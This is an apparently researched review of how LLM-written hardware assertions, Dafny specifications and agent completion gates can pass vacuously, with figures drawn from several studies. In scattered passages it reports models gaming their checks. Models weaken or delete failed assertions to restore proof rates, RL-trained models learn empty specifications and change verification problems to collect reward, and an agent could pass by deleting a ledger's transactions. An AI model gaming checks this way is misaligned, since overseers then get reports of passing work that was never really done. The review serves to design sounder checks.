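The sets raised an alarm on 184 of the 211 buggy versions, a recall of 0.87. They also raised one on 122 of the 211 correct versions, so only 184 of the 306 alarms were justified, a precision of 0.60. An assertion that always failed would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. GPT-5-mini came close to that, with a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.57.

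The high recall therefore overstates how well the assertions detect bugs. A set that misstates the specification will often fail on the buggy version for the same reason it fails on the correct one, and the test counts this as a detected bug. Based on the published counts, between 62 and 89 of the 211 sets (29% to 42%) failed on the buggy version and passed on the correct one. GPT-5.5 had the best precision, 0.72, but its assertions still raised false alarms on 7 of 20 correct modules.

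At most 27 sets accepted both versions, which Nie and colleagues take as a sign that the model had copied the implementation. So when the models were given a specification and explicitly told to follow it, they got the specification wrong more often than they copied the code. This may not hold in ordinary use, where the prompt doesn't say that the code contains a bug.

To catch one of the real bugs, an assertion has to check which side the data leaves from. A network repeater has two sides, A and B, and data that enters on one side should leave on the other. In the buggy version, the outputs were swapped, so data left on the side where it had entered. An assertion that no data is lost would pass on this version, and not vacuously, because data does enter and leave. GLM 5.1 added its own counter of the items travelling from A to B and asserted that the output on side B is valid exactly when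 the counter is above zero. It wrote similar assertions for the other direction and for the data itself. All eight of its assertions held on the correct version, and six failed on the buggy one.

A second real bug affected a function that spreads memory addresses over several banks. The higher output bits were wired incorrectly, but only in configurations with four or eight banks, and the library's production chips used 16. The bug remained for several years. A simple check that the output changes when the input changes would have missed it. GPT-5.5 caught it by writing out the exact formula in the specification for each output bit.

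### Repairs that weaken the assertions

Nie and colleagues also let five models revise their assertions over up to seven rounds on 40 of the modules. After each round, the models received the failed and vacuous assertions, the undetected faults and the logic outside the formal core. On average, non-vacuous proofs rose by 21.1 percentage points, fault detection by 10.6 points and formal-core coverage by 13.2 points.

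The proof rate usually rose within the first two rounds, while fault detection went up and down. Nie and colleagues explain that the models tend to delete or weaken failed assertions, which restores the proof rate but can also remove the condition that was detecting faults. When the models later add assertions to recover coverage, some of those also fail.

On the arbiter, such a repair might look like this. The model has written `req2 |=> s_eventually gnt2` and receives the trace in which client 2 waits forever. It changes the assertion to

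```
req2 && !req1 |=> gnt2
```

The new version passes, and its antecedent is reachable. It is a sensible assertion that detects a fault the original set might have missed. But the requirement that client 2 eventually get the grant under competition is gone, and the vacuity check will not report that loss.

GPT-5-mini's results show the same pattern. Between the second and fifth versions of its assertions, non-vacuous proofs rose from 59.3% to 80.6% and vacuous passes fell from 0.4% to zero, but fault detection fell from 43.2% to 28.3%. A change from one round to the next is weak evidence, though, because the figures for different rounds may describe rather different sets of modules. After the first round, for example, the model's fault detection dropped from 95.1% to 43.2% as the share of modules that compiled rose from 47.5% to 85%.

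Repairs can also create vacuous passes. DeepSeek V4 Pro's share rose from 2.0% at the start to 13.3% after three rounds, then fell to 0.4% by the end.

### Assertions from a specification alone

Engineers often want assertions before the design is finished. *AssertLLM2* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 83 open-source designs, including processors, encryption units and memory controllers, which average almost 2,900 lines of code. Six models received only a cleaned-up English specification of each design. JasperGold checked their assertions on the correct design, and those it proved were then tested on 20 faulty versions, each with one injected bug. Using only proven assertions prevented false alarms from being counted as detections.

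Wu and colleagues ran every model three times on each design. The table gives the average for a single run, and its last column gives the result of pooling the assertions from all three runs.

| Model | Proven / syntactically valid assertions | Cone-of-influence coverage | Proof coverage | Bugs detected, one run | Bugs detected, three runs pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 / 38 | 65.7% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
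| GPT-5.2 | 22 / 30 | 61.7% | 22.5% | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 / 20 | 62.5% | 20.2% | 9.8% | 18.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 / 22 | 58.7% | 16.8% | 9.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 8 / 18 | 54.9% | 12.8% | 6.8% | 12.2% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 5 / 13 | 37.3% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 8.0% |

A single run therefore detected between 5% and 12% of the bugs. (The peak given in the paper's text for pooled runs is in the high twenties, but the highest value in its results table is 18.5%.) For most of the models, more than half of the design's logic lies upstream of some assertion, but proving the assertions required less than a quarter of it.

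Wu and colleagues illustrate the gap with an assertion that at most one bit of a bus B is high at a time. A lot of logic may feed into B, which makes the cone of influence large. But the last circuit before B may guarantee the property by itself, as a decoder does when it switches on one output line for each input value. The proof then depends only on the decoder, and the assertion misses faults upstream. For the proof to cover the upstream logic, the assertion would have to state which bit should be high and when.

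Better proof coverage does not guarantee better bug detection either. On a design for the PRESENT cipher, cone-of-influence coverage and proof coverage were both close to their maximum, but bug detection was only moderate.

Pooling three runs improved bug detection more than cone-of-influence coverage. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, detection almost doubled, while coverage rose from 62.5% to 66.9%. The assertions from different runs evidently covered much the same logic but constrained it in different ways. Pooling runs may be an easy way to catch more bugs, but three runs also give an engineer three times as many assertions to review.

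AssertLLM2 and HierSVA used different setups, so the gap between roughly 10% in AssertLLM2 and 70% in HierSVA doesn't measure progress between two generations of models, although HierSVA's models are mostly newer. HierSVA's models could read the correct source code, and many of its modules are small. AssertLLM2 withheld the code, used complete designs, and placed its bugs in logic connected to signals that the specification mentions. It also doesn't report vacuous passes separately, so readers can't tell how many of the proven assertions had unreachable antecedents.

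In a second task, Wu and colleagues gave the models the specification and a version of the code with five bugs, and counted how many bugs the assertions detected. For the PRESENT cipher, the buggy code helped the model find the discrepancies and do better than it did with the correct code. On larger designs such as openMSP430, a small processor, the model did much worse, apparently because it followed the faulty implementation.

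Two studies found weak assertions for I2C, a simple serial link between chips. *AssertGen* (2025) detected 31.14% of the faults in an I2C design, while two earlier systems, AssertLLM and Spec2Assertion, each detected less than 2%. *DeepAssert* (2025) examined the assertions AssertLLM wrote for I2C when asked for ones about the design's deeper behaviour, and found that most only checked a signal's width in bits. The signal's declaration fixes its width, so these assertions will pass on almost any faulty version of the logic.

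*AssertGen* also argues that a set of assertions does not need to detect a high share of random faults, because engineers usually write assertions for selected important properties. This is a fair point when the detection rate is 30% or even 10%, since an injected fault may affect something that nobody cares about. But it is a poor defence of a set that detects hardly any faults, unless someone can name the important property that the set protects.

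### A clock that is never unknown

Injected faults can show that an assertion constrains the design, but not that it expresses the specification. *SpecAlign* addresses this gap and opens with an assertion that a language model wrote about the clock signal `wb_clk_i`.

The assertion requires `!$isunknown(wb_clk_i)` at each rising edge of the clock outside reset, so the clock must not be "unknown" at that moment. Hardware simulators use "unknown" for a signal that they cannot determine to be 0 or 1, for instance because nothing has initialised it. This check can be useful on a data signal, but here it tests the same clock whose edge triggers the assertion. If the clock were stuck at "unknown", it would have no rising edges, and the simulator would never evaluate the assertion. Formal tools normally work with only 0 and 1, in which case the assertion holds on any design.

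The default vacuity check doesn't apply because the assertion is not an implication, but other tests described so far find the problem. If we replace the clock inside the brackets with an arbitrary signal that is always 0 or 1, the assertion still holds, so it is vacuous in its only signal. It also detects no faults, and its proof needs none of the design's logic. This example alone therefore doesn't require a judgement about meaning, although *SpecAlign* uses it to argue for one.

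In the paper's method, GPT-5 translates each assertion back into an English sentence, then compares that sentence with the specification three times. Each time, it labels the assertion "entails" if the specification supports all of it, "contradicts" if the specification conflicts with some part, and "unknown" if some part is neither supported nor contradicted. The majority label is used, and a tie goes to the most critical label. If the final label is "contradicts", GPT-5 writes feedback and revises the assertion, for up to three rounds.

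The 46 proven but contradictory assertions mentioned at the start come from this comparison between the judge and JasperGold:

| Label from the judge | Proven by JasperGold | Refuted by JasperGold |
|---|---|---|
| Entails | 55 | 23 |
| Contradicts | 46 | 43 |
| Unknown | 51 | 63 |

According to the judge, about 30% of the proven assertions contradict the specification, as do 33% of the refuted ones. The judge's labels are too unreliable to conclude from these similar rates that a proof is little evidence of whether an assertion agrees with its specification. JasperGold found counterexamples to 23 of the 78 assertions the judge marked "entails". Because the designs were trusted reference versions, *SpecAlign* counts those 23 as mistakes by the judge.

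In the prompt printed in the paper, the label "contradicts" covers properties that are too weak, too strong or vacuously true, as well as genuine conflicts. The prompt has only two labels, and the model is instructed to choose "entails" when uncertain. The paper's text instead describes three labels and a cautious rule for ties. It is unclear which version produced the results.

The revision rounds cut contradictory assertions from 148 to none on one design and from 142 to 6 on another. Supported assertions rose from 8 to 66 on the first and from 21 to 92 on the second. Most assertions ended up labeled "unknown", often because they described details of the code that the specification does not mention. GPT-5 judged the assertions, wrote the feedback and scored the result, so these numbers mainly show that it can revise assertions to fit its own feedback. An engineer could still use the labels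 to decide which assertions to read first.

### Comparing with a reference property

If a correct version of the property already exists, a solver can replace the judge. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, had models translate precise English descriptions into assertions and compared each result with a reference assertion. The solver checks whether each of the two implies the other under the same clock and the same assumptions about the environment. Suppose the reference is `req2 |=> s_eventually gnt2`. Each candidate falls into one of four classes:

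| Candidate | Relation to the reference | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| `req2 \|-> ##1 s_eventually gnt2` | each implies the other | equivalent |
| `req2 && !req1 \|=> s_eventually gnt2` | only the reference implies the candidate | constraint widening |
| `req2 \|=> gnt2` | only the candidate implies the reference | constraint tightening |
| `req1 \|=> gnt1` | neither implies the other | no relationship |

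This comparison doesn't use a design, so design faults can't be confused with property faults. It also catches every tautology, unless the reference is one too. Any property implies a tautology, so a tautological candidate always falls under "widening". The weakened assertion from the repair example, `req2 && !req1 |=> gnt2`, neither implies the reference nor follows from it, because it requires nothing when both clients are requesting but sets a tighter deadline than the reference where it does apply.

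Fu and colleagues grouped their test cases by how deeply the reference assertion nests its operators. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for the task and compared it with general-purpose models, of which Gemini 3 Flash did best. The rates cover only outputs with valid syntax:

| Nesting depth | Fine-tuned model, equivalent to the reference | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.2% | 64.7% |
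| 3 | 79.1% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 44.6% |

At the deepest nesting level, about 30% of the general models' assertions were logically unrelated to the reference, compared with about 20% of the fine-tuned model's. So models often write a different property from the one intended, even when the English states the trigger, the response and the timing. With deeper nesting, the property they write is more often unrelated to the intended one than slightly too weak or too strong.

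The fine-tuned model's lead would probably be smaller on other data. Its training and test assertions came from the same proprietary industrial collection, and GPT-5.2 wrote the English descriptions for both from the assertions themselves. Engineers describe requirements less precisely and in more varied styles.

The larger obstacle to using this method outside a benchmark is that it needs a correct assertion as a reference, and a team that already has one does not need a model to write another. Shashank's protocol instead compares two model-written versions, but two models can misread a sentence in the same way. A strict comparison also rejects acceptable alternatives. It counts `req2 |=> gnt2` as wrong here, although an engineer might want exactly that assertion if the specification elsewhere requires a grant within one tick. *FVEval*, an earlier benchmark that Nie and colleagues discuss,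 therefore reports partial equivalence when one property implies the other.

A candidate assertion that matches its reference perfectly still needs a vacuity check on the actual design, because both can pass vacuously, as they do on the chip with the tied-off request line.

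## Vacuity checks as filters and feedback for language models

A generation system can use a vacuity verdict to discard the assertion, send the verdict back to the model for a revision, or turn the verdict into a training score for the model. A check may be good enough for one use but not for another.

If the system only discards assertions, each wrong verdict affects only one assertion. A missed vacuous pass stays in the report and looks like a proof, while a false alarm removes a useful assertion. The defensive assertion about double grants is especially likely to be discarded, because its antecedent is unreachable exactly when the arbiter is correct. A filter needs reliable verdicts and a way for engineers to keep such assertions.

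Feedback should also include the cause of the vacuity. If the antecedent of `req2 |=> s_eventually gnt2` is unreachable, someone may have tied off the request line, left an old assumption in place or chosen the wrong signal, and each case needs a different response. A model told only that its assertion is vacuous can pass the check by substituting any antecedent that does occur. Nie and colleagues have already found models deleting or weakening assertions that failed.

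Vacuity checks must meet the strictest requirements when they are used in training. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely over many rounds, so a vacuous property that a filter only occasionally misses could become the model's usual answer. The score should therefore rise with the strength of the property, and it must take little compute because the tool has to score a very large number of attempts.

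### Asking a language model whether a property is vacuous

*LASSO* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that filters out vacuous security properties before any formal tool runs. The properties are for systems-on-chip, which combine processors, encryption units and other blocks on one chip. GPT-4o writes them from specifications and summaries of the code, then judges which are vacuous. The system translates the rest into SVA and checks them in JasperGold. *LASA* (2025), an earlier preprint by the same team, describes the same approach. Both papers list eleven earlier systems and mark all of them as lacking a vacuity check.

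The published version gives counts for eight designs, which add up as follows:

| Stage | Total |
|---|---|
| Properties generated | 450 |
| Judged relevant and semantically correct | 377 |
| Judged non-vacuous | 357 |
| Assertions written from these | 357 |
| Assertions judged correct | 348 |

The vacuity step thus removed 20 of 377 properties, or about 5%. The prompts in the appendix show that this plausible-looking rate does not come from a vacuity test. The first of two prompts lists nine theorems, mostly from Kupferman and Vardi's work, with an instruction to memorise them as "vacuity checking rules". In the next, the model has to judge whether each property is non-vacuous, on the stated basis that a non-vacuous property must fail at least one of the nine.

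A property cannot fail a theorem of this kind. Five of the nine give the time or memory needed to solve some problem, such as checking a formula for vacuity or deciding whether an interesting witness exists. The arbiter property cannot fail such a theorem, just as the number 12 cannot fail the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Three others are equivalences, one of which relates two classes of formula and holds for every formula in the logic. The last gives a way to obtain an interesting witness from a counterexample.

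Only one of the equivalences contains a usable test. A part ψ has no effect on φ in a design M exactly when φ[ψ ← true] and φ[ψ ← false] have the same truth value in M. This holds only if ψ has a single polarity, a condition the paper's wording omits. The earlier property about whether gnt1 is settled one tick ahead is an exception to the theorem as printed, but finding such an exception wouldn't show whether a pass is vacuous either. To apply this substitution test, someone has to make both replacements and run a model checker on each. The prompt replaces the test with a request for a true-or-false answer from a language model.

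The paper also gives opposite rules for a property that violates a theorem, which is non-vacuous according to the prompt but vacuous according to the main text. No property can violate a theorem, so the prompt's rule would reject all 377 properties and the main text's rule would accept them all. GPT-4o did neither, so it presumably relied on its general idea of vacuity. That may work for an antecedent that contradicts itself, but whether an antecedent is reachable depends on the design.

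The paper's example of a rejected property shows the difficulty:

```
(validCounter > 1) |=> (validCounter == $past(validCounter) - 1)
```

`$past` gives a signal's value at the previous tick, so the assertion requires a counter above 1 to go down by one. Ankireddy and colleagues call it potentially vacuous because the antecedent is never true if the counter is stuck at 0 or 1. By that reasoning, almost every implication is potentially vacuous, since its antecedent could also turn out never to be true. A `cover` run on `validCounter > 1` would show whether the counter ever goes above 1. If it does, the filter has discarded a precise check of how the counter works.

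They concede that more robust vacuity rules, or refinements of the existing ones, could help filter out vacuous properties. They thus admit that some may get through, but they still treat the theorems as rules that need improving.

The later JasperGold runs provide better evidence. They find counterexamples to false assertions and measure how much of each design the proofs depend on. When coverage falls below 80%, the system prompts the model for more properties. The best proof coverage for the eight designs ranges from 80% to 92%, which a set of mostly empty assertions could not reach. But empty assertions do not change coverage, so these figures do not show whether the filter worked.

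The system also found five bugs in a version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, that the organisers of a hacking competition had filled with faults. For this task the model also received threat models and lists of the assets to protect. One of the assertions requires that a serial receiver report no parity error while parity checking is off. A counterexample to it must contain data received with parity checking off, so its antecedent is reachable on the buggy design. These assertions are therefore not antecedent failures on that design, regardless of the prompt's result.

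JasperGold could have tested the filter directly. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues use it to check the antecedent of every assertion. Running the same check on all 377 properties would have shown how many of the 20 rejections were right and how many of the other 357 properties were vacuous.

### Verdicts from a formal tool

In *Modular End-to-End Pipeline for Formal Property Verification using Large Language Models* (2026), Müller, Jha and colleagues take their vacuity figures from JasperGold. Their system breaks a specification into short descriptions of behaviour, has a model turn each into assertions, and matches the signal names to the design. It takes only these names from the source code, so that the assertions do not copy the implementation. They tested the system on two OpenTitan modules, a timer (`aon_timer`) and a pattern generator (`pattgen`), and compared it with GPT-5 Chat given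 a single prompt.

"Assertion coverage" in the table below is the share of assertions that affect the design and are not vacuous. "Formal coverage" is the share of the design that the assertions cover. The columns after "Valid syntax" leave out assertions with syntax errors.

| Module | Model | Assertions written | Valid syntax | Passed | Assertion coverage | Formal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
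| `aon_timer` | Gemma 3 | 158 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 92.1% | 8.3% |
| `aon_timer` | Qwen 3 | 117 | 61.5% | 25.0% | 87.8% | 40.2% |
| `aon_timer` | GPT-5 mini | 222 | 66.2% | 49.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% |
| `aon_timer` | Baseline | 27 | 100% | 24.1% | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| `pattgen` | Gemma 3 | 196 | 17.9% | 20.0% | 95.5% | 0.9% |
| `pattgen` | Qwen 3 | 98 | 78.6% | 33.7% | 83.0% | 18.0% |
| `pattgen` | GPT-5 mini | 230 | 23.9% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 38.4% |
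| `pattgen` | Baseline | 65 | 96.9% | 49.2% | 100% | 31.4% |

Assertions can have a good vacuity figure and still cover little of the design. On the pattern generator, Gemma 3's assertion coverage is 95.5%, the second highest in the table, but its assertions cover less than 1% of the design. Of its 196 assertions, about 35 had valid syntax and about seven passed. GPT-5 mini did much better, but the baseline used a different model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the pipeline.

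The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from two modules and one run per combination, but between 5% and 17% of the pipeline's valid assertions had inadequate assertion coverage. In HierSVA, the vacuous share averaged 2.7%. The gap may come partly from the different measures and partly from the inputs, because HierSVA's models could read the source code and see which conditions occur.

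The paper prints an assertion before and after the steps that adapt names and fix syntax. For one of the generator's two channels, the check before those steps is:

```
$rose(event_done_ch0_l) |-> ##1 !event_done_ch0_l
```

`$rose` is true when a signal has just gone from 0 to 1, so this requires the channel's "done" signal to drop again after one tick. The corresponding check afterwards is:

```
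done_ch0 && !$past(done_ch0) |-> ##1 !$rose(done_ch0)
```

The assertion now says that a signal that has just risen must not rise again at the next tick. A signal that is already high cannot rise, so no design could violate this. An antecedent check would still accept the assertion as soon as the channel finished a pattern. The syntax-repair prompt instructs the model to preserve the meaning, but the timing requirement became a tautology somewhere between the two versions.

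The pipeline logs JasperGold's list of unreachable checks for a human expert. It sends only syntax errors back to the model, once by default. It therefore measures vacuity but does not use it as a filter or as feedback.

Afsharmazayejani and Tan (2026), in *PALM*, return more of the tool's output to the model but do not check vacuity. They compared language models with conventional program analysis for two jobs: finding the relevant signals, and writing the assertion around them. If JasperGold's log contains an error, such as an undeclared signal, a model gets up to five attempts to repair the files. Across 60 combinations of design and property, the results were:

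| Finds the signals | Writes the assertion | Valid syntax | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program analysis | Language model | 93% | 45% |
| Language model | Program analysis | 83% | 40% |
| Program analysis | Program analysis | 72% | 42% |
| Language model | Language model | 58% | 27% |

Because the designs are correct, Afsharmazayejani and Tan take a failed proof as a sign that the assertion is wrong. They also take a successful proof as a sign that the assertion is right, but that does not follow, because a tautology would also be proved.

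Adding an automatic vacuity filter to this benchmark would delete every correct version of one useful property, which requires a controller in an illegal state to move to a safe one. Another of the benchmark's properties requires the state always to be one of the declared legal values, and on any design that satisfies it, the recovery property passes vacuously. An engineer would still want the recovery property, since a disturbance such as a voltage glitch could force a real chip into a state that the design itself never enters.

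The systems also differ in what they return to the model:

| System | How it judges vacuity | What the model receives for revision |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | a language model's opinion | syntax errors, counterexamples, coverage gaps |
| Müller and colleagues | JasperGold | syntax errors |
| PALM | no check | errors from the tool's log |
| HierSVA | VC Formal, antecedents only | failed and vacuous assertions, undetected faults, uncovered logic |

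Of these four, only HierSVA returns a tool's vacuity result to the model, and its share of vacuous assertions did not fall steadily from round to round. None of the four shows the model which possible cause made an antecedent unreachable.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose we train a model to write assertions for the original arbiter, where client 1 has priority. An assertion scores 1 if the checker proves it and its antecedent is reachable, and 0 otherwise.

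| Candidate | Proven | Antecedent reachable | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `req2 \|=> s_eventually gnt2` | no | yes | 0 |
| `req2 && !req2 \|=> gnt2` | yes | no | 0 |
| `req1 \|=> gnt1` | yes | yes | 1 |
| `req2 \|=> $past(req2)` | yes | yes | 1 |

The last candidate requires that if client 2 is requesting at one tick, then at the next tick it must have been requesting one tick earlier. This is true of every design. The antecedent check stops the model from writing contradictions, but it rewards this empty assertion as much as a meaningful one about client 1.

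The empty assertion is also the safer choice. If the checker proves 80% of the model's serious attempts, those attempts average 0.8 points, while "x now, so x one tick ago" earns 1 point for any signal x that is ever high. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If three serious attempts in a group of four fail and the fourth answer uses the template, the average is 0.25, and training reinforces only the template. This is most likely to happen on the hardest designs, where good assertions would be most useful.

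Replacing both occurrences of `req2` with a free signal exposes this template. But this test still accepts `req2 && !req1 |=> gnt2`, which avoids the starvation problem by excluding competing requests. Better vacuity checks filter out more empty answers, but they don't give the model a reason to prefer strong properties to weak ones.

Researchers have seen this behaviour when training models on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny specification has preconditions (`requires`), which callers must meet, and postconditions (`ensures`), which the code must then guarantee. *Re:Form* (2025) rewarded a model when the verifier confirmed its specification for given code, and the model learned to get this reward by writing weak specifications that the code trivially satisfied. *Re:Form* then added a reward based on the logical subset relation, which can distinguish stronger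 specifications from weaker ones.

A rising average reward can hide such behaviour. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a Dafny model's average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 before training to 0.539 at the final checkpoint, where its average on the training problems was 0.752. The paper cautions that this average mixes genuine successes with cases where the model changed the verification problem and still passed the anti-cheating checks, so the paper also includes an inspection of the outputs.

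*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards specifications for strength. It runs a method on sample inputs, records the outputs, and has a language model propose wrong outputs for the same inputs. A candidate specification must first compile and pass the verifier, and its reward then depends on the share of wrong input-output pairs it rejects.

Their example is a method that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The strong specification also covers empty arrays, and it requires the result for a non-empty array to be one of the array's elements.

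| Input | Wrong output | Weak specification | Strong specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| empty array | 99 | accepts | accepts |
| Score | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The verifier can prove both specifications, so a reward based only on proof would be the same for both. The score also handles a form of antecedent failure. With the precondition "false", the verifier passes any code, but the score counts inputs outside the precondition as accepted, so the specification would score zero. A specification with the postcondition "true" would also score zero.

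On a benchmark unlike the training data, a seven-billion-parameter model trained this way achieved relative improvements of 50% in verification success and 26% in completeness over ordinary fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues also report better results than a baseline trained in the style of *Re:Form*, across four base models. This second comparison is more informative about the reward because both methods used reinforcement learning.

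The reward still depends on which wrong outputs the language model generates. Like mutation coverage, it also relies on the existing code being correct, so if the maximum method had a bug, the reward could favour specifications that rule out the right answer.

For hardware assertions, *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each output against a reference assertion, using the same four-way comparison as Fu and colleagues. The examples below use the reference `req |-> ##[1:3] ack`, which requires an acknowledgement one to three ticks after a request.

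| Relation | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each implies the other | 1.0 | `req \|=> ##[0:2] ack` |
| Only the reference implies the candidate | 0.6 | `req \|-> ##[1:5] ack` |
| Only the candidate implies the reference | 0.4 | `req \|-> ##1 ack` |
| Neither implies the other | 0 | `ack \|-> ##1 req` |

The scores contain no separate term for vacuity. A tautology always falls in the second row, so the empty assertion `req |-> req` should score 0.6. That is higher than the 0.4 for `req |-> ##1 ack`, which sets too tight a deadline but does check for an acknowledgement.

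How much harm this could do depends on how training uses the score. In the main method, a small model learns from a larger teacher that is given the reference. The score determines which of the small model's outputs to train on, and the teacher supplies what it would have written at each position, so the small model is not simply learning to repeat its own empty assertion. In a separate experiment, Zou and colleagues used almost the same scores as direct rewards with GRPO, which would reinforce an empty assertion whenever the rest of its group scored lower.

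The main method seems unaffected. On a benchmark of machine-written descriptions, the small model beat its teacher by 7.5 percentage points on assertions with time limits and by 11.4 points on liveness assertions. This evaluation used JasperGold to check equivalence, so tautologies could not have produced the gain.

### A completion check that passes when nothing is there

Language models now also carry out whole tasks as agents, which requires a way to determine when a task is finished. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies the harness, which is the software around an agent. Before the harness accepts a task as done, a separate program called a gate checks the result. The gate may be a test suite or a short script, and the agent cannot edit it.

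They borrow the word "vacuous" from model checking to describe a gate that passes when the work it should inspect is missing or empty. In one example, an agent has to repair a set of accounts, and the gate checks that debits equal credits and that every transaction has a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so the agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, which the prompt forbade but the gate did not check for.

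Another gate looks for invented legal citations. It builds its search pattern from a file of known law reports and checks every citation the pattern matches. An invented citation to a report missing from the file never matches, so the gate finds nothing to check and passes the document.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 vacuous gates in 57 tasks from their own catalogue, all in code that had already passed review. The figure applies only to their gates, but it shows that reviewers can read a check line by line and miss this fault. They fix this by having a gate first confirm that the work exists. The accounts gate now also checks that no original transactions are missing, which catches partial deletion.

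They then tested the repaired gates on 209 deliberately damaged results, and the gates accepted none. When they froze the gates and introduced a new family of faults, the gates accepted 23.3% of the results with those faults. A training reward has a similar weakness if its checks stay fixed, because a perfect score may mean only that the model has dealt with the faults those checks cover.

The paper describes a second fault, self-attestation, in which the party being checked controls the answer that the check relies on. LASSO's filter comes close to this because GPT-4o both writes the properties and decides whether they are vacuous.

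According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, vacuity detection is largely automatic for temporal properties, but "nothing equivalent exists" for gates made of commands and test suites. That claim is too strong, because their own definition suggests an automatic test, which is to empty the agent's files and see whether the gate passes. Ball and Kupferman also published a more general method for executable checks in 2008.

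In Ball and Kupferman's setting, the specification is a program that receives the input and output of the program under test and returns true or false. A branch of the specification has no effect on a test suite if replacing its code with "return false" leaves every result the same. The tool finds such branches by marking each branch of the specification as it runs. If any branch is unmarked at the end, the pass is vacuous. Marking adds very little work to running the tests. Ball and Kupferman look only for branches that can contribute to a "true" result, since reaching any other branch means finding a bug.

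One of their examples is a program that should replace every "01" in a string with "21". When it reads "00", it mistakenly copies both zeros and moves past them, so it misses a "01" that begins with the second zero. The string 0110100, slightly shortened from their test, runs every branch of the program and gives the correct output. But the specification has a separate branch for "001", which should become "021", and this test never reaches it. An obvious test for that branch is 001, which exposes the bug because the program returns it unchanged.

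They use a similar method for a monitor, a small automaton that runs alongside a circuit and gets stuck when the circuit violates a property. In their example, the circuit should acknowledge each request within two ticks. Three test runs pass and use every transition of the circuit, so ordinary coverage does not reveal a problem. However, the monitor never takes its transition for an acknowledgement without a new request. This points to a bug in the circuit, which acknowledges a request only when another arrives, so a single request can wait forever.

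Branch marking would flag both faulty gates. The code that checks each transaction's category never runs when the ledger is empty, and the code that checks each citation never runs when the document's only citation is an invented one from an unknown report. A harness could get this from an ordinary coverage tool, provided the tool measures coverage within individual lines. Bhardwaj and colleagues found tests that collect all the bad items in one line and then assert that the list is empty. A tool that counts only whole lines would mark both lines as executed even when there were no items to check.

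The method also misses some of the faults that matter most to a harness. If the agent deletes all but one transaction, the category check still runs, so every branch gets its mark. If a document contains a genuine citation from a known report as well as the invented one, checking the genuine citation is enough to mark every branch, and the gate passes the document.

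## Loop invariants that hold but prove nothing else

A language model that writes verified software usually has to supply loop invariants as well as code and contracts. Some of these invariants may be true but contribute nothing to the proof, like y ≤ 100 in the first loop example. The replacement test for hardware properties does not find such invariants, because a proof must establish an invariant as well as rely on it.

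The following loop adds up the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1:

```
i := 0;  s := 0;
while i < n {
    s := s + i;
    i := i + 1;
}
```

The precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is s = n(n−1)/2. For n = 4, the loop computes 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, which matches the formula. An invariant for this loop has to hold on entry (initiation), still hold after every iteration (consecution), and imply the postcondition when the loop exits (sufficiency).

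| Candidate | Initiation | Consecution | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | yes | yes | no |
| i ≥ 0 | yes | yes | no |
| i ≤ n | yes | yes | no |
| s = i(i−1)/2 | yes | yes | no |
| i ≤ n and s = i(i−1)/2 | yes | yes | yes |

The constant "true" is an invariant of every loop, and i ≥ 0 is an invariant of almost any loop that counts i up from zero. Neither mentions s, the variable that holds the sum, so neither can prove anything about the sum.

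The candidate in the last row succeeds. It holds on entry because i and s are both 0 and n is at least 0. Each iteration adds i to s, giving i(i−1)/2 + i = (i+1)i/2, which is the formula for i + 1. The body runs only when i < n, so i is still at most n after it increases by 1. On exit i is also at least n, so i equals n, and substituting n for i in the formula for s gives the postcondition.

The third and fourth rows each omit one of the two conjuncts (the parts joined by "and"). The remaining conjunct is still a valid invariant, but it is not sufficient in either case. Without i ≤ n, the invariant allows a state with n = 3, i = 5 and s = 10, in which the loop has ended with the wrong sum. Without the equation, it allows n = 3, i = 3 and s = 7.

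### An invariant has both polarities

The replacement test works for a part that has a single polarity. An invariant I occurs four times in the three conditions:

(p ⇒ I), (I and B, then one iteration, ⇒ I), (I and not B ⇒ q)

The invariant I is a goal with positive polarity in initiation and an assumption with negative polarity in sufficiency. It is both in consecution, because the verifier assumes I at the start of an iteration and must prove it at the end.

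Replacing I with "true" makes initiation and consecution hold trivially, but sufficiency fails. Replacing it with "false" makes consecution and sufficiency hold trivially, but initiation fails. Neither constant is therefore the hardest replacement. More generally, weakening an invariant makes initiation easier to prove and sufficiency harder. It can make consecution easier or harder, since the verifier has less to prove but also less to assume.

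Replacing the part with a free signal, Armoni and colleagues' remedy for mixed polarity, doesn't help here either. For loops, the equivalent test would check whether the three conditions hold for every predicate in place of I. The predicate "false" breaks initiation for any loop that can start, so the test would never flag an invariant of such a loop, not even "true". Even without this problem, the test could not distinguish good invariants from bad ones, because it removes the invariant before checking anything.

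### Deleting one conjunct at a time

To test whether the proof needs a conjunct, one can delete it and recheck all three conditions for what remains. If they still hold, the proof did not need the conjunct. The author derived this test from the three conditions; it is not a published method.

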